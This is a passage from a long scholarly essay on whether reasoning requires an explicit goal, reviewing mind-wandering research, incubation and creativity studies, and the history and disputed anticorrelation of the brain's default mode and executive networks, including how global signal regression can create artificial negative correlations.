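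Irving and Glasser defend the unguided-attention view, which Irving had developed into a model of the brain with the neuroscientist Kalina Christoff and others. Seli and colleagues claim that researchers cannot use logic or evidence to choose between the definitions. Irving and Glasser reply that researchers can ask which definition best explains all the data, including thought experiments and the way people ordinarily talk, and should turn to family resemblances only if none does. They cite studies in which 822 people read descriptions of a character's thoughts and judged whether her mind was wandering. Whether the thoughts were unguided explained between four and twenty times as much of the variation in these judgments as the features in rival definitions. Another 153 participants contrasted mind-wandering with rumination, which casts some doubt on the claim that people commonly recognise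 repetitive thoughts as mind-wandering.

The ordinary meaning of "mind-wandering" matters more than usual here because so many experiments depend on participants deciding whether the word applies to them, but it doesn't settle how scientists should classify thoughts. Seli and colleagues recommend that researchers state which feature they are studying and how they explained it to participants, and Irving could accept this advice without accepting their theory. A psychologist interested in Martin's inference would need to ask whether he had been trying to find anything out, and whether he would have felt pulled back to Clare if distracted. She would also need to ask why he believed that Clare had lied, since she couldn't tell an inference from an association using only a record of where his thoughts went.

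## What reports and experiments show about wandering thought

Martin's realisation about Clare left no outward trace, so a researcher could learn about it only by asking him. Psychologists usually do this by experience sampling, which means interrupting people at intervals to ask what they were just thinking about. Newman (2021) gives examples of the questions put to participants during the arrow-key task, such as whether they were ruminating on one thing, whether they were directing their thoughts at all, or whether their minds were wandering freely. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues used a simpler probe with three possible answers: the task on the screen, a creativity task that came next, or something unrelated to the experiment.

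Neither probe would have recorded that Martin had just drawn a conclusion. Probes also miss most thoughts. In *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* (Klinger, 2013), trained participants estimated how long their latest thoughts had lasted. The median was five seconds, and the mean was nine seconds in the laboratory and fourteen outside it. Murray and colleagues' probes came about a minute apart, so they would catch roughly one thought in seven. An inference as quick as Martin's could easily fall between probes.

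### How much people's minds wander

Molinaro and Bar (2025) estimate in *Spontaneous thought as play* that people spend 25 to 50 percent of their lives thinking about things detached from their activities and surroundings. Klinger estimates that mind-wandering makes up a third to a half of waking thoughts. Both figures cover thoughts unrelated to what the person is doing, so they include goal-directed thinking, such as when a student solves calculus problems in her head during a lecture.

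The answer also depends heavily on what the researcher counts. In the first study by Murray and colleagues, people doing an easy task were thinking about something else at 39 percent of the probes. Some of those thoughts were about the creativity task they would do next, and excluding them lowers the figure to 28 percent. For people doing a harder task, the same exclusion lowers the figure from 18 to 11 percent.

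None of these percentages measures undirected thought. Klinger describes a study in which people rated their thoughts on three features that researchers had used to define daydreaming: whether a thought was fanciful, whether it was independent of the current activity, and whether it was unintended. A thought's rating on one feature barely predicted its rating on the others. Mills, Irving and colleagues (2018) found a similar result for freely moving thought in their phone-app study. *The neural correlates of ongoing conscious thought* (Smallwood, Turnbull and colleagues, 2021) cites that study as evidence that thought can feel dynamic whether people are focused on a task or have none. For example, someone listening to a lecture can drift among ideas about it. So the share of thought that moves freely could be well above or well below the usual estimates of mind-wandering.

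### What wandering thoughts are about

Klinger's explanation of where the mind wanders, the theory of current concerns, has four steps:

1. Someone commits herself to a goal, such as finding a new job. While she is pursuing it, she has what Klinger calls a current concern.
2. The concern makes her sensitive to cues connected with the goal, either in her surroundings or in her own thoughts.
3. A cue sets off a slight emotional response, which may begin about a third of a second later, before she is aware of it. The more she values the goal, the stronger the response.
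4. If she is in a position to pursue the goal, she acts or thinks about it deliberately. If she isn't, the response remains a mere thought, and her mind wanders to the job.

A thought can itself be a cue, so one wandering thought can set off another. If Ruth had been meaning to buy paint, for example, thinking of the public holiday might have led her to think of the hardware shop.

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which participants heard two stories at once, one in each ear, for fifteen minutes. They used a switch to show which story they were listening to. At certain points, the experimenters had changed a few words in one story to relate to one of the participant's own goals, and a few words in the other to relate to someone else's. For example, a participant who wanted to enter a helping profession heard "What do they need, what can be given?" in the middle of an unrelated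 passage. Ten seconds later the tape paused, and she reported what she was thinking and what she last remembered hearing.

Participants remembered an average of 2.8 passages per session about their own goals and 1.4 about other people's. Judges who didn't know which passages were which found that participants' thoughts related to 3.7 passages about their own goals and 2.0 about other people's. The difference disappeared when participants heard tapes made for somebody else, so the altered passages weren't simply more interesting. The effect seems to persist in sleep. Experimenters played words to seven sleepers and woke them eight seconds later. Words about the sleeper's own goals turned up in 34 percent of the dream reports, and words about other people's goals in 11 percent.

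People can't easily switch this sensitivity off. They are slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word relates to one of their goals. They are also slower to decide whether a string of letters is a word when a goal-related word appears in a part of the screen they were told to ignore.

These experiments support the claim that goals influence which thoughts come to mind, but they don't show that people have those thoughts for the sake of their goals. The woman who wanted to help people for a living couldn't advance her career by thinking about a sentence on a tape. Klinger makes a similar distinction by calling deliberate thinking "operant" and wandering thought "respondent", the psychologist B. F. Skinner's terms for behaviour aimed at a reward and for reflexive responses to a stimulus. Although Klinger attributes most of what people think about to their goals, he doesn't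 regard a wandering thought as a step the thinker takes towards a goal. This fits Irving's view that goals can motivate thoughts without guiding them, and it gives little support to the explicit-end thesis.

Klinger also argues that wandering thought has a functional aim. He reasons that anything that takes up as much as half of conscious brain activity must have helped humans survive, and that every adaptation evolved to serve the pursuit of goals, directly or indirectly. The first step is doubtful, because a common activity may be a by-product of something else. Many people spend hours with a tune stuck in their heads, but it doesn't follow that natural selection favoured this. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a person has an aim when their mind wanders, only that the wandering has a function.

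He also uses "goal" very broadly, to mean any endpoint of behaviour, including food, sleep, an aesthetic experience or finding out more about something. It is hard to think of a topic with no connection to any of these. When people in a brain scanner rated how closely their spontaneous thoughts related to their goals, the average was 4.2 on a seven-point scale, close to the middle, so many of the thoughts may have had little to do with their goals.

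Molinaro and Bar suggest that some of these thoughts concern fictional goals, which people imagine but never mean to pursue. Their example is someone who considers how to survive a plane crash by using a blanket as a parachute. They compare this to a child trying to make a love potion from sticks, leaves and mud, and argue that both activities develop the ability to plan. This is a proposal, not an experimental finding. The daydreamer may reason carefully about the blanket, and she has a goal in mind, but she isn't trying to achieve it. A defender of the explicit-end thesis could say that an imagined goal is enough, but then reasoning would not have to be for the sake of anything the reasoner wants.

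### Whether a wandering mind solves problems

The mathematician Henri Poincaré was working on a problem about certain functions when he left on a trip and forgot about it. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw how the functions connected to a remote part of mathematics. Psychologists call the time away from a problem incubation, and a 2009 meta-analysis by Sio and Ormerod found that people generally do better after a break, especially if they spend it on an undemanding task. Minds wander more during undemanding tasks, so perhaps the wandering helps.

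*Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea on 145 participants, mostly women. They first listed unusual uses for two everyday objects, such as a brick, with two minutes for each object. One group then spent twelve minutes on an easy task, saying whether an occasional coloured digit was odd or even. A second group did a harder version, which required remembering the digit before each coloured question mark. A third sat quietly, and a fourth had no break. Everyone then listed uses for the same two objects and for two new ones, and earned points for uses that almost no one else had listed.

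The group that did the easy task improved significantly more than each of the other groups on the old objects, but the groups didn't differ on the new ones, so the easy task hadn't made people more creative in general. The easy-task group also reported more mind-wandering than the group with the harder task (2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale), but no more thoughts about the creativity problems. Baird and colleagues concluded that tasks that let the mind wander may help people find creative solutions.

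However, the people who sat quietly reported almost as much wandering (2.35) and didn't benefit from it. Teng and Lien (2022) point this out in *Propensity or diversity?* and add that Baird and colleagues didn't check whether people whose minds wandered more during the break improved more. A difference between two tasks could have many causes besides wandering.

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the result. Smeekens and Kane (2016) found no relation between wandering and the quality of people's ideas in any of three experiments, nor did Steindorf and colleagues. Murray and colleagues ran two studies with preregistered main measures. In the first, 186 people listed uses for an object only after the break, so they had no earlier attempt to return to. In the second, which was much closer to the original, 257 people listed uses for a marble or a balloon, did an easy or a hard task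 for twelve minutes, and then tried again. Those with the easy task were thinking about something else at 44 percent of the probes, compared with 13 percent for those with the hard task. But the two groups' ideas for the repeated object scored about the same, 2.48 and 2.51 out of five.

The replications weren't exact, because Murray and colleagues used human judges to rate the ideas and told participants that a second round was coming. They also interrupted participants with probes, whereas Baird and colleagues had asked about mind-wandering only afterwards. The interruptions might have removed the benefit, but Steindorf and colleagues found no difference between breaks with and without probes. Murray and colleagues conclude that psychologists should stop using the 2012 result to support theories of mind-wandering. That seems right, since the effect hasn't appeared in larger samples.

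They leave open the possibility that wandering sometimes helps, and suspect that the experiments measured the wrong thing, since task-unrelated thoughts include worrying about an exam. In *The Shower Effect* (2024, first released in 2022), Irving, McGrath and colleagues instead asked people how freely their thoughts had moved from topic to topic. According to the University of Virginia, participants listed uses for a brick or a paperclip, watched a three-minute video, and then went back to their lists. Some saw two men folding laundry, and others saw the restaurant scene from *When Harry Met Sally* in which Meg Ryan's character fakes an orgasm. The two experiments had 222 and 118 participants, according to The Independent's *Scientists discover why we have our best ideas in the shower*.

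People whose minds wandered more during the film scene came up with more ideas, but there was no such link for the laundry video. Irving and colleagues think that creative ideas require a balance between focused thinking and random association. ScienceAlert explains that, under this proposal, a dull task constrains thoughts too little, and people get distracted or keep thinking about the original problem. The finding is a correlation, although the university's article says that wandering "made participants more creative". The experimenters chose which video people watched but did not control how much their minds wandered, and inventive people's minds may just wander more during a good film.

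Recent studies haven't settled whether mind wandering during a break helps creativity. Teng and Lien compared 29 people who did an easy task, 30 who practised focused breathing and 31 who had no break. Only the breathing group did better than the no-break group, on a measure of how varied their ideas were. People whose wandering thoughts covered more topics also gained more on that measure, which suggests that variety may matter more than the amount of wandering. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people and found no relation between wandering and how much they improved at listing uses for objects. But in a preregistered study of story-writing, McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, found that people whose minds wandered more during a ten-minute break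 tended to improve more. They measured wandering by asking people about it after the break.

### Problems with one right answer

Thinking of a new use for a brick usually doesn't involve drawing a conclusion. The idea of using it as a doorstop may come by association, so even a large, reliable effect on this test would reveal little about reasoning. Problems with one right answer are more relevant, though psychologists have studied them less.

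Tan and colleagues used a number puzzle, which is the closest of these tasks to reasoning. Participants see a row of digits and work through it in pairs. If the digits in a pair match, they answer with that digit. If not, they answer with the remaining one of the three digits in use. Each row takes seven answers, and the last is always the same as the second. Participants aren't told this, but anyone who notices it can skip most of the work. They did 90 rows, took a break and did 300 more. Those who discovered the hidden rule after the break had reported more mind-wandering during it.

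Noticing the rule is a good example of induction, but people may well have noticed it while working through the later rows, when they had a task and a strong reason to look for shortcuts. As Teng and Lien point out, the people who found the rule also rated themselves as more creative, so they may already have differed from the others.

Another puzzle gives people three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". Leszczynski and colleagues found that people whose minds wandered more during a break solved more of these puzzles afterwards. According to Teng and Lien, this held only when the task during the break included words from the unsolved puzzles, so people who seemed to be wandering may have been working on the puzzles. Du and colleagues found a benefit only for easy puzzles that people had already seen, and only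 for wandering that they were aware of (a correlation of 0.39). This may be a chance result, because the set had only two easy puzzles and the researchers tested many other correlations without finding an effect.

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people make complicated choices better after being distracted than after thinking them over. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2006, participants read about four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the rest. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When the descriptions were long, the people who had solved anagrams picked the best car more often. Dijksterhuis took this to show that they had weighed the features unconsciously.

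Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people, under the conditions most likely to produce the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined earlier studies and found that only those with small samples had reported an advantage. So there is no good evidence that distraction helps people make better decisions. Even if it did, this would support unconscious reasoning rather than reasoning without a goal, because the participants who solved anagrams knew they would have to choose a car.

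### The ideas of physicists and writers

In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable (2019) studied people working on their own problems. In a nightly survey over two weeks, Gable asked 45 physicists and 53 professional writers, mainly screenwriters, to report their most important creative idea of the day and what they were doing and thinking about when it came. A second study followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. An idea counted as coming during mind-wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work, such as paying a bill, and thinking about something unrelated to the idea.

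About a fifth of the ideas met this test in both studies. Participants rated them as no less creative or important than their other ideas, both on the day and some months later. Ideas about problems they had been stuck on were roughly twice as likely to have come during mind wandering as ideas about problems on which they were making steady progress (26 against 14 percent in the first study, and 20 against 9 percent in the second).

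A fifth isn't a large share if people's minds wander for a quarter to a half of their waking lives. Gable accepts that people may have had the ideas outside work partly because they spend much of the day not working, and that deliberately looking for a solution may be more efficient. But one clear case of reasoning without a goal would refute the explicit-end thesis, even if reasoning with a goal is more efficient.

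### Whether an earlier goal is still at work

Poincaré had stopped thinking about the functions, but he presumably still wanted to understand them, so a defender of explicit ends can say his idea on the omnibus served a goal he had never given up. An opponent can reply that the goal helped cause the idea, but that he didn't have the idea in order to achieve the goal. Both accounts predict the same sudden idea, so his case doesn't clearly support either one.

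In every incubation experiment, the experimenter sets the problem before the break, so participants may still be trying to solve it during the break. Baird and colleagues reduced this difficulty by not mentioning a second round until the break was over, which left participants no reason to keep working. But a two-minute limit had cut everyone off in the first round, and according to Klinger's theory, people's thoughts can keep returning to an unfinished task they still care about.

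Asking people what they were thinking about doesn't remove the doubt. Smallwood and colleagues warn that the situation and people's own motives can bias their reports without their noticing. Someone who says she wasn't thinking about the brick may be right about her conscious thoughts and still have been working on the problem unconsciously. But we can't assume she was just because she came back with a better answer.

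A better test would look for conclusions about questions the thinker had never asked, like Martin's about Clare. Gable's surveys come closest. Around a quarter of all the ideas concerned a problem or project the person hadn't been working on. Gable left these ideas out when comparing problems people were stuck on with problems they were making progress on, but the published percentages imply that they made up between a third and slightly over half of the ideas that came during mind-wandering. The person wasn't returning to a problem she had put aside, but she may still have had a standing wish to find something new to write about or investigate, and she knew she would be asked that evening for her best idea. Gable also didn't ask what the ideas were based on. A physicist who realises in the supermarket that two of her assumptions conflict has drawn a conclusion, but a screenwriter who pictures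 a car going off a bridge may not have inferred it from anything.

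## How the two networks were found and whether they oppose each other

A survey can't establish whether the physicist in the supermarket inferred something or merely pictured it, so it is tempting to look for the answer in her brain. Many neuroscientists came to think that the DMN and the executive network oppose each other, so that one quietens as the other becomes active. Someone could use this to argue:

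1. Reasoning requires the executive network.
2. Undirected thought depends on the DMN.
3. The two networks are not active at the same time.
4. So nobody reasons while her thought is undirected.

If this argument is sound, neither Ruth in the shower nor Martin on his walk was reasoning, so the most obvious counterexamples to the explicit-end thesis fail. The third premise comes from how neuroscientists discovered the networks, and some of the evidence for it depends on how they cleaned up their data.

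### Activity during the control condition

Early brain-imaging studies used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Like later fMRI studies, they compared two conditions, and many laboratories used a simple control condition, such as lying still or looking at a cross.

Buckner (2012), in *The serendipitous discovery of the brain's default network*, recalls finding as a graduate student that some brain regions were more active when volunteers looked at a cross than when they produced words. He and his colleagues remarked only that looking at the cross "may require distinct processing resources". Other laboratories also saw and ignored similar results, partly because they were studying memory or language and partly because unexplained activity in the control condition made it a poor baseline. In a 1991 debate, Richard Frackowiak told Marcus Raichle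 that it was quite wrong to use a control state in which a person might be "dreaming about anything you like".

In 1995, Nancy Andreasen and colleagues used PET to study how people remember their own past, and noticed that much the same regions were active when volunteers remembered and when they rested. They joked that "rest" stood for Random Episodic Silent Thinking, and suggested that resting volunteers were recalling past experiences and planning future ones. If so, the supposedly empty resting baseline of many experiments included thinking with explicit goals.

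In 1997 Gordon Shulman and colleagues pooled the results of several PET studies. Raichle and colleagues later described nine studies, with 132 people in total, in which volunteers either did a task with an image or merely looked at it. Buckner counts ten studies. The regions that became more active during a task depended on the task, but largely the same regions became less active every time. These included areas along the midline at the back of the brain, the medial prefrontal cortex, and parts of the parietal and temporal lobes.

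Such comparisons can't show whether these regions were more active than usual during passive viewing or less active than usual during the tasks. Buckner now thinks it simplest to call them more active in the passive condition.

### Raichle's baseline

Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, looked for an absolute baseline of brain activity. They based it on the fraction of oxygen that each region takes from the blood reaching it. This fraction falls when a region briefly becomes more active, because its blood flow rises by more than its oxygen use. At rest the fraction is nearly uniform across the brain, although blood flow varies almost fourfold, so they used the brain's average fraction as the baseline. A region would count as activated if it took less than the average and as deactivated if it took more.

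Raichle and colleagues measured the fraction in two groups of 19 people who lay awake with their eyes closed. None of the 13 regions from Shulman's analysis differed significantly from the average, so by this definition none was activated. Some visual areas took a larger fraction than average, presumably because the volunteers' eyes were shut. Blood flow in the 13 regions also didn't change significantly when 11 other people went from lying with their eyes closed to looking at a cross. The researchers concluded that demanding tasks reduce ongoing activity in these regions, rather than rest increasing it. They called this activity a default mode, and proposed that it gathers and evaluates information about the person's surroundings and body.

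A brain region can be active at baseline. In the first group, blood flow was 37 percent above the brain's average in the posterior midline region and 28 percent above it in a medial prefrontal one. Both regions count as at baseline because their oxygen use was also high, so supply matched demand. Raichle and colleagues distinguish this continuous activity from a brief activation in support of a task.

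The measurement also couldn't show that the volunteers had no goals, because it recorded blood flow and oxygen rather than reports of what people were thinking. The "goal-directed behaviors" that Raichle and colleagues contrast with the default mode were laboratory tasks.

### From separate regions to opposed networks

Shulman's analysis found regions that respond alike to tasks, but it didn't show that they work together. To test this, researchers looked at slow fluctuations in the fMRI signal of people at rest. They chose a small "seed" area and correlated its signal with the signal in the rest of the brain. A correlation of 1 means that two signals rise and fall in step, 0 means that neither predicts the other, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls.

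In 2003 Greicius and colleagues applied this method to the default regions. The signal in the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with that in the lower front part of the cingulate cortex and several other default regions. The pattern was virtually identical when volunteers did a visual processing task, so the connections weren't peculiar to rest. The researchers also chose three areas on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex that had become more active during a cognitive task. At rest, all three were negatively correlated with the posterior cingulate. They suggested that this might be how the brain reduces DMN activity during demanding thought.

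Fox, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks*, extended the idea to the whole brain. They used fluctuations in resting people's brain activity to identify two widely distributed networks, which they called "diametrically opposed". Tasks routinely increase activity in the regions of one network and reduce activity in those of the other. The signals were positively correlated within each network and negatively correlated, or anticorrelated, between the two.

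The volunteers weren't performing any task, so the opposition appeared to come from how the brain is organised and not from the experimenter's instructions. Fox and colleagues suggested that people's responses to tasks and their behaviour reflect this organisation. The two groups of regions became known as the task-positive and task-negative networks, labels that make the third premise of the argument sound almost true by definition.

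### How averaging can create opposition

The raw fMRI signal tends to rise and fall together across most of the brain. Some of these shared fluctuations reflect the activity of neurons, but others come from breathing, heartbeat, head movements and changes in carbon dioxide in the blood. Many researchers, including Fox and colleagues, removed the shared fluctuations by global signal regression, which averages the signal over the whole brain at each moment, then removes from each point the part that tracks that average.

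In 2009 Murphy, Birn and colleagues showed in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that global signal regression produces negative correlations whether or not the brain contains any. An imaginary brain with only two regions, x and y, shows why. The simplest version of the procedure takes the mean of the two signals at each moment and subtracts it from both.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
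|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region x | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Region y | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Mean of x and y | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| x minus the mean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| y minus the mean | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The original signals mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.74. Subtracting their average from each makes the correlation exactly −1. This happens with any two signals whose difference varies over time, because x − (x + y)/2 is (x − y)/2, and y − (x + y)/2 is the same quantity with a minus sign. If the signals differ only by a constant, the subtraction leaves no fluctuations to correlate.

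Unlike simple subtraction, regression multiplies the average by a different factor for each region before subtracting it. But these factors average 1, so the remainders still add up to zero at every moment. Murphy and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of signals with random rhythms and noise, and the correlation after the correction was −1 every time.

A real scan covers many thousands of points, so the effect on any one pair is much weaker, but the same algebra applies. If the remainders add up to zero, the seed's remainder is the negative of the sum of the others. Its covariances with the other points (the correlations before adjusting for how much each signal varies) must therefore add up to a negative number, so at least one point must be negatively correlated with the seed. Murphy and Fox (2017), in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity*,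 add that the correlations themselves are centred only approximately on zero.

Murphy and colleagues also scanned 12 people at rest for ten minutes each and measured how activity across the brain correlated with a seed in the posterior cingulate. Before the correction, no volunteer had a clear negative correlation with the seed in more than 0.59 percent of the brain, but afterwards the average was about 5 percent. The correction also made the volunteers look far more alike. Without it, a few people had opposed networks while others had networks that rose and fell together, with correlations between the two networks ranging from −0.51 to 0.62. With it, the average correlation was −0.71.

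Small timing differences can also look like opposition. Blood vessels respond more slowly in some parts of the brain than in others, so two regions whose neurons are active at the same time may produce fMRI signals a second or more apart. Murphy and colleagues simulated signals that were identical except for delays of up to an eighth of a cycle. After the correction, about half of these signals were negatively correlated with the seed.

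Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012), in *Trouble at Rest*, simulated brains with three unrelated regions and a shared background signal. When they removed the true background, the correlations between regions disappeared, as they should have. When they removed the whole-brain average instead, the first region became negatively correlated with the other two. The average contains a little of each region's own signal, so subtracting it from the second region adds an inverted trace of the first. Researchers can't remove just the true background from real brain data because they don't know exactly what it is.

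### What remains without the correction

These results show that global signal regression can create opposition, but not that it created all the opposition Fox and colleagues found. In *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression* (2012), Chai, Nieto Castañón and colleagues removed noise another way. They measured fluctuations in the brain's white matter and in the fluid in and around the brain, where the signal is unlikely to come from neural activity, and removed those fluctuations from the rest of the scan. This method doesn't force the remainders to add up to zero.

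The researchers scanned 15 people for ten minutes after telling them to keep their eyes open and "think of nothing in particular". The medial prefrontal cortex was negatively correlated with all six of the task-positive areas they examined, but only when they removed at least three noise components from each of the two sources. The correlations were statistically significant, though weaker than with the older method, global signal regression. Unlike the new method, global signal regression also produced a negative correlation between the medial prefrontal cortex and parts of the visual cortex, where the researchers expected none.

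But when Chai and colleagues removed neither the global signal nor the noise components, they found no negative correlations at all. The two networks seem to move in opposite directions only relative to fluctuations they share. These shared fluctuations can hide the opposition, but whether to subtract them depends on the question. Murphy and Fox make a similar point about ripples on a windy pond, where an observer needs the common movement to find the direction of the wind but may have to remove it to find where a pebble fell in.

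Murphy and Fox led the papers that took opposite sides in 2009, which makes the points they agree on somewhat more credible. They accept that global signal regression forces a mixture of positive and negative values on every person's scan, but it doesn't determine where in the brain the negative values fall or require them to fall in the same places in different people. They also mention a study of a circuit linking the frontal cortex and the amygdala in rats. The circuit's regions were anticorrelated in awake rats with or without the regression, but not in anaesthetised rats even with it. The study shows that the regression doesn't produce opposition between every pair of regions, but it doesn't show that the human networks oppose each other, because the circuit isn't the DMN.

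In *Fast transient networks in spontaneous human brain activity* (2014), researchers recorded the magnetic fields of resting brains rather than blood flow, and found patterns of activity that lasted only 100 to 200 milliseconds. The anticorrelation between the DMN and part of the dorsal attention network, which directs attention to the outside world, was consistent with the brain being unable to pass directly from one of these brief states to the other. This suggests that the two networks do compete. But states this short can alternate several times in the second or more that people usually take to remember two facts and see what follows from them.

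The older term "task-positive" also combines networks that do different things. *The Hierarchical Organization of the Default, Dorsal Attention and Salience Networks* (2017) summarises evidence that the core of the DMN is reliably anticorrelated with the dorsal attention network and the salience network, which detects important events. Both are separate from the executive network. However, Chai and colleagues' six areas included the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, a main part of the executive network, so the DMN does not oppose only outward attention.

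Some opposition is probably real, but a negative correlation is far from enough to support the third premise. Even if the average correlation were −0.71, the almost certainly too strong figure that Murphy and colleagues obtained after the correction, both networks would be above their own averages about an eighth of the time, assuming the two signals are normally distributed. If the signals were unrelated, it would be a quarter of the time. An eighth of a ten-minute scan is about 75 seconds, which is long enough for a good deal of reasoning. The signals also measure departures from each region's average, so a network that is below its average hasn't switched off.

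### Tasks that engage the default mode network

As early as 1999, before the DMN had its name, Jeffrey Binder and colleagues had evidence that it is active during some directed tasks, not only when people have no goal. Most tasks that quieten these regions require people to extract information from a picture or sound, as Buckner explains. Binder and colleagues instead gave volunteers a challenging task that depended on what they already knew. The default regions were more active during this task than during a perceptual one, much as they are at rest. The researchers proposed that these regions retrieve stored knowledge and use it to solve problems and make plans.

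Spreng and colleagues tested planning directly in 2010. Volunteers planned how to achieve personal goals in one task and how to move puzzle pieces into a set arrangement in another. Planning for personal goals engaged the DMN, and planning the puzzle moves engaged the dorsal attention network. Both tasks also engaged the executive network, whose activity was coupled with that of whichever other network the task engaged.

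This is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. Someone working out how to achieve a personal goal is doing what Hobbes called regulated thinking. She has an explicit goal and is reasoning by almost anyone's definition, and her DMN and executive network are active together. The study is also evidence against treating DMN activity as a sign that someone lacks a goal. It suggests that the network responds more to where the material for thought comes from, since people must draw their personal plans from memory but can see the puzzle in front of them.

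Even that explanation is incomplete. In 2015 Crittenden and colleagues had volunteers switch between simple judgments about things on a screen. DMN regions became more active when the next judgment was very different from the last, but not when it was similar. Smith and colleagues repeated the result in 2018 with 24 people. They found that the same regions also became more active during short rests and when volunteers started work again afterwards, which is almost the opposite of letting the mind wander. They suggested that the DMN represents the broader context of what a person is doing, which she needs to consult when it changes and which remains prominent when she rests.

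Vatansever and colleagues reported in 2017 that the DMN was more active, and its regions more strongly connected, when people applied a card-sorting rule they had already learned than when they were working out the rule. They compared its role to an autopilot. This may be relevant to Ruth, who already knows that shops in her town close on public holidays and only has to apply the rule to today. The card sorters had a goal, though, because they were following an experimenter's instructions, so the study doesn't show that people apply familiar rules without one.

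These studies reach different conclusions about what the DMN does, and it may not have a single function. Detailed scans of individual people suggest that it is several networks whose regions lie side by side. Remembering a holiday and guessing what a friend thinks may use different networks, but a map averaged over many people would blur them together.

### Imaging deliberate reasoning

The first premise is that reasoning requires the executive network. In 2011 Prado and colleagues combined 28 imaging studies of deduction, with 382 participants. The studies most consistently found activity in frontal and parietal regions of the left hemisphere and in the left basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Arguments about relations, such as "Ann is taller than Beth, and Beth is taller than Carol", engaged partly different regions from arguments about categories or arguments using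 "if".

In 2018, Wertheim and Ragni analyzed 47 studies of relational reasoning. They found activity in frontal and parietal regions during both deduction and induction. Induction also engaged the basal ganglia and the inferior parietal cortex.

Most of these regions resemble the executive network more than the DMN. The inferior parietal cortex is harder to classify. Buckner includes the inferior parietal lobule in the DMN, while Chai and colleagues use the same name for areas that are anticorrelated with the DMN. Both can be right, because the area is large and different parts of it belong to different networks. The region's name alone therefore doesn't show whether induction engages the DMN.

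Neither analysis shows that reasoning requires the executive network. Deduction experiments typically present unfamiliar premises, which people have to read, hold in mind and combine before choosing an answer, often under time pressure. The executive network does all of this in tasks that involve no deduction, too. Researchers also subtract the activity in a comparison condition, so if volunteers make an effortless inference in both conditions, the activity it causes cancels out and only the activity from the extra effort remains.

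All the participants had also been told to reason, so each had an explicit goal. Researchers can learn only about directed reasoning from such studies, however many they combine. To find out whether an inference like Martin's engages the same regions, they would have to scan people drawing conclusions nobody asked for.

### The triple network model

Many neuroscientists now describe the brain's large-scale organisation in terms of three networks: the DMN, the executive network and the salience network. The salience network's main regions are the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the midline. In the usual version of this triple network model, the salience network detects something important and switches the brain between the other two. For example, if a driver is thinking about dinner when the car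 in front brakes, the salience network would reduce activity in the DMN and increase it in the executive network.

Pham, Odutola and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Triple Network Model*, reviewed research that uses this model and found its description of all three networks too simple. They call the label "task-negative" misleading because DMN regions are active in many tasks as well as in inward thought. They describe the executive network as a coalition of smaller networks whose boundaries depend on the researcher's choice of brain atlas and recording method. They say the salience network influences the other two in ways that depend on the situation, which is a weaker claim than saying it switches between them. Some researchers have proposed that the switching happens through the timing of brain rhythms, but Pham and colleagues say nobody has yet reliably matched the networks found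 by electrical recording with those found by fMRI.

Pham and colleagues searched for papers that mention the triple network model by name, and much of what they found concerns disorders such as schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease. Their review is therefore a better guide to how researchers use the model than to how healthy people think. They also don't deny that the networks sometimes compete. In one study they describe, while people held information in mind, a brain rhythm over the front of the head became stronger as activity in several DMN regions fell. The older view predicts this for such a task. Spreng and colleagues' planning task had a different result, so whether the DMN is quiet depends on what a person is thinking about.

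The argument against Ruth and Martin fails without the third premise. Even if idle thought depends on the DMN and reasoning depends on the executive network, both networks can be active while people think about their own lives, as Ruth and Martin were doing.

### What a comparison with rest can establish

Comparing rest with a task can show that some brain regions stay very active when a person has no assigned task, and that they usually become less active when the person looks closely at something on a screen. Researchers have found this so often that there is no serious doubt about it. It also shows that the brain can be active in an organised way without instructions.

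But a volunteer who stops resting and starts a task receives an instruction, turns her attention to something outside herself, makes more effort and acquires a new goal. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two scans. The experiments on directed tasks suggest that outward attention explains much of it, since the DMN becomes active again when people pursue a goal by consulting their own memories and knowledge. Goals may also matter, but a comparison with rest can't isolate their effect, because people at rest have goals too.

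To test the explicit-end thesis in a scanner, researchers would need to compare people who draw the same conclusion from the same beliefs, some of whom had been looking for it and some of whom hadn't. Even if the two groups' brain activity differed, the difference might reflect only the search. Ruth tries to remember the date at the kitchen table but not in the shower, so her brain activity would probably differ between the two cases even if her step from the holiday to the closed shop were exactly the same.

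## Brain imaging, lesion and stimulation studies of wandering thought

Comparing rest with a task can't show what people were thinking, so some researchers use experience sampling in the scanner and examine brain activity in the seconds before each question. Others study patients with damage to part of the DMN, or stimulate the network electrically and see what changes. These methods give better evidence about undirected thought, but few of the researchers asked whether the thinker had a goal, let alone whether one thought was her reason for the next.

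### Asking people in the scanner

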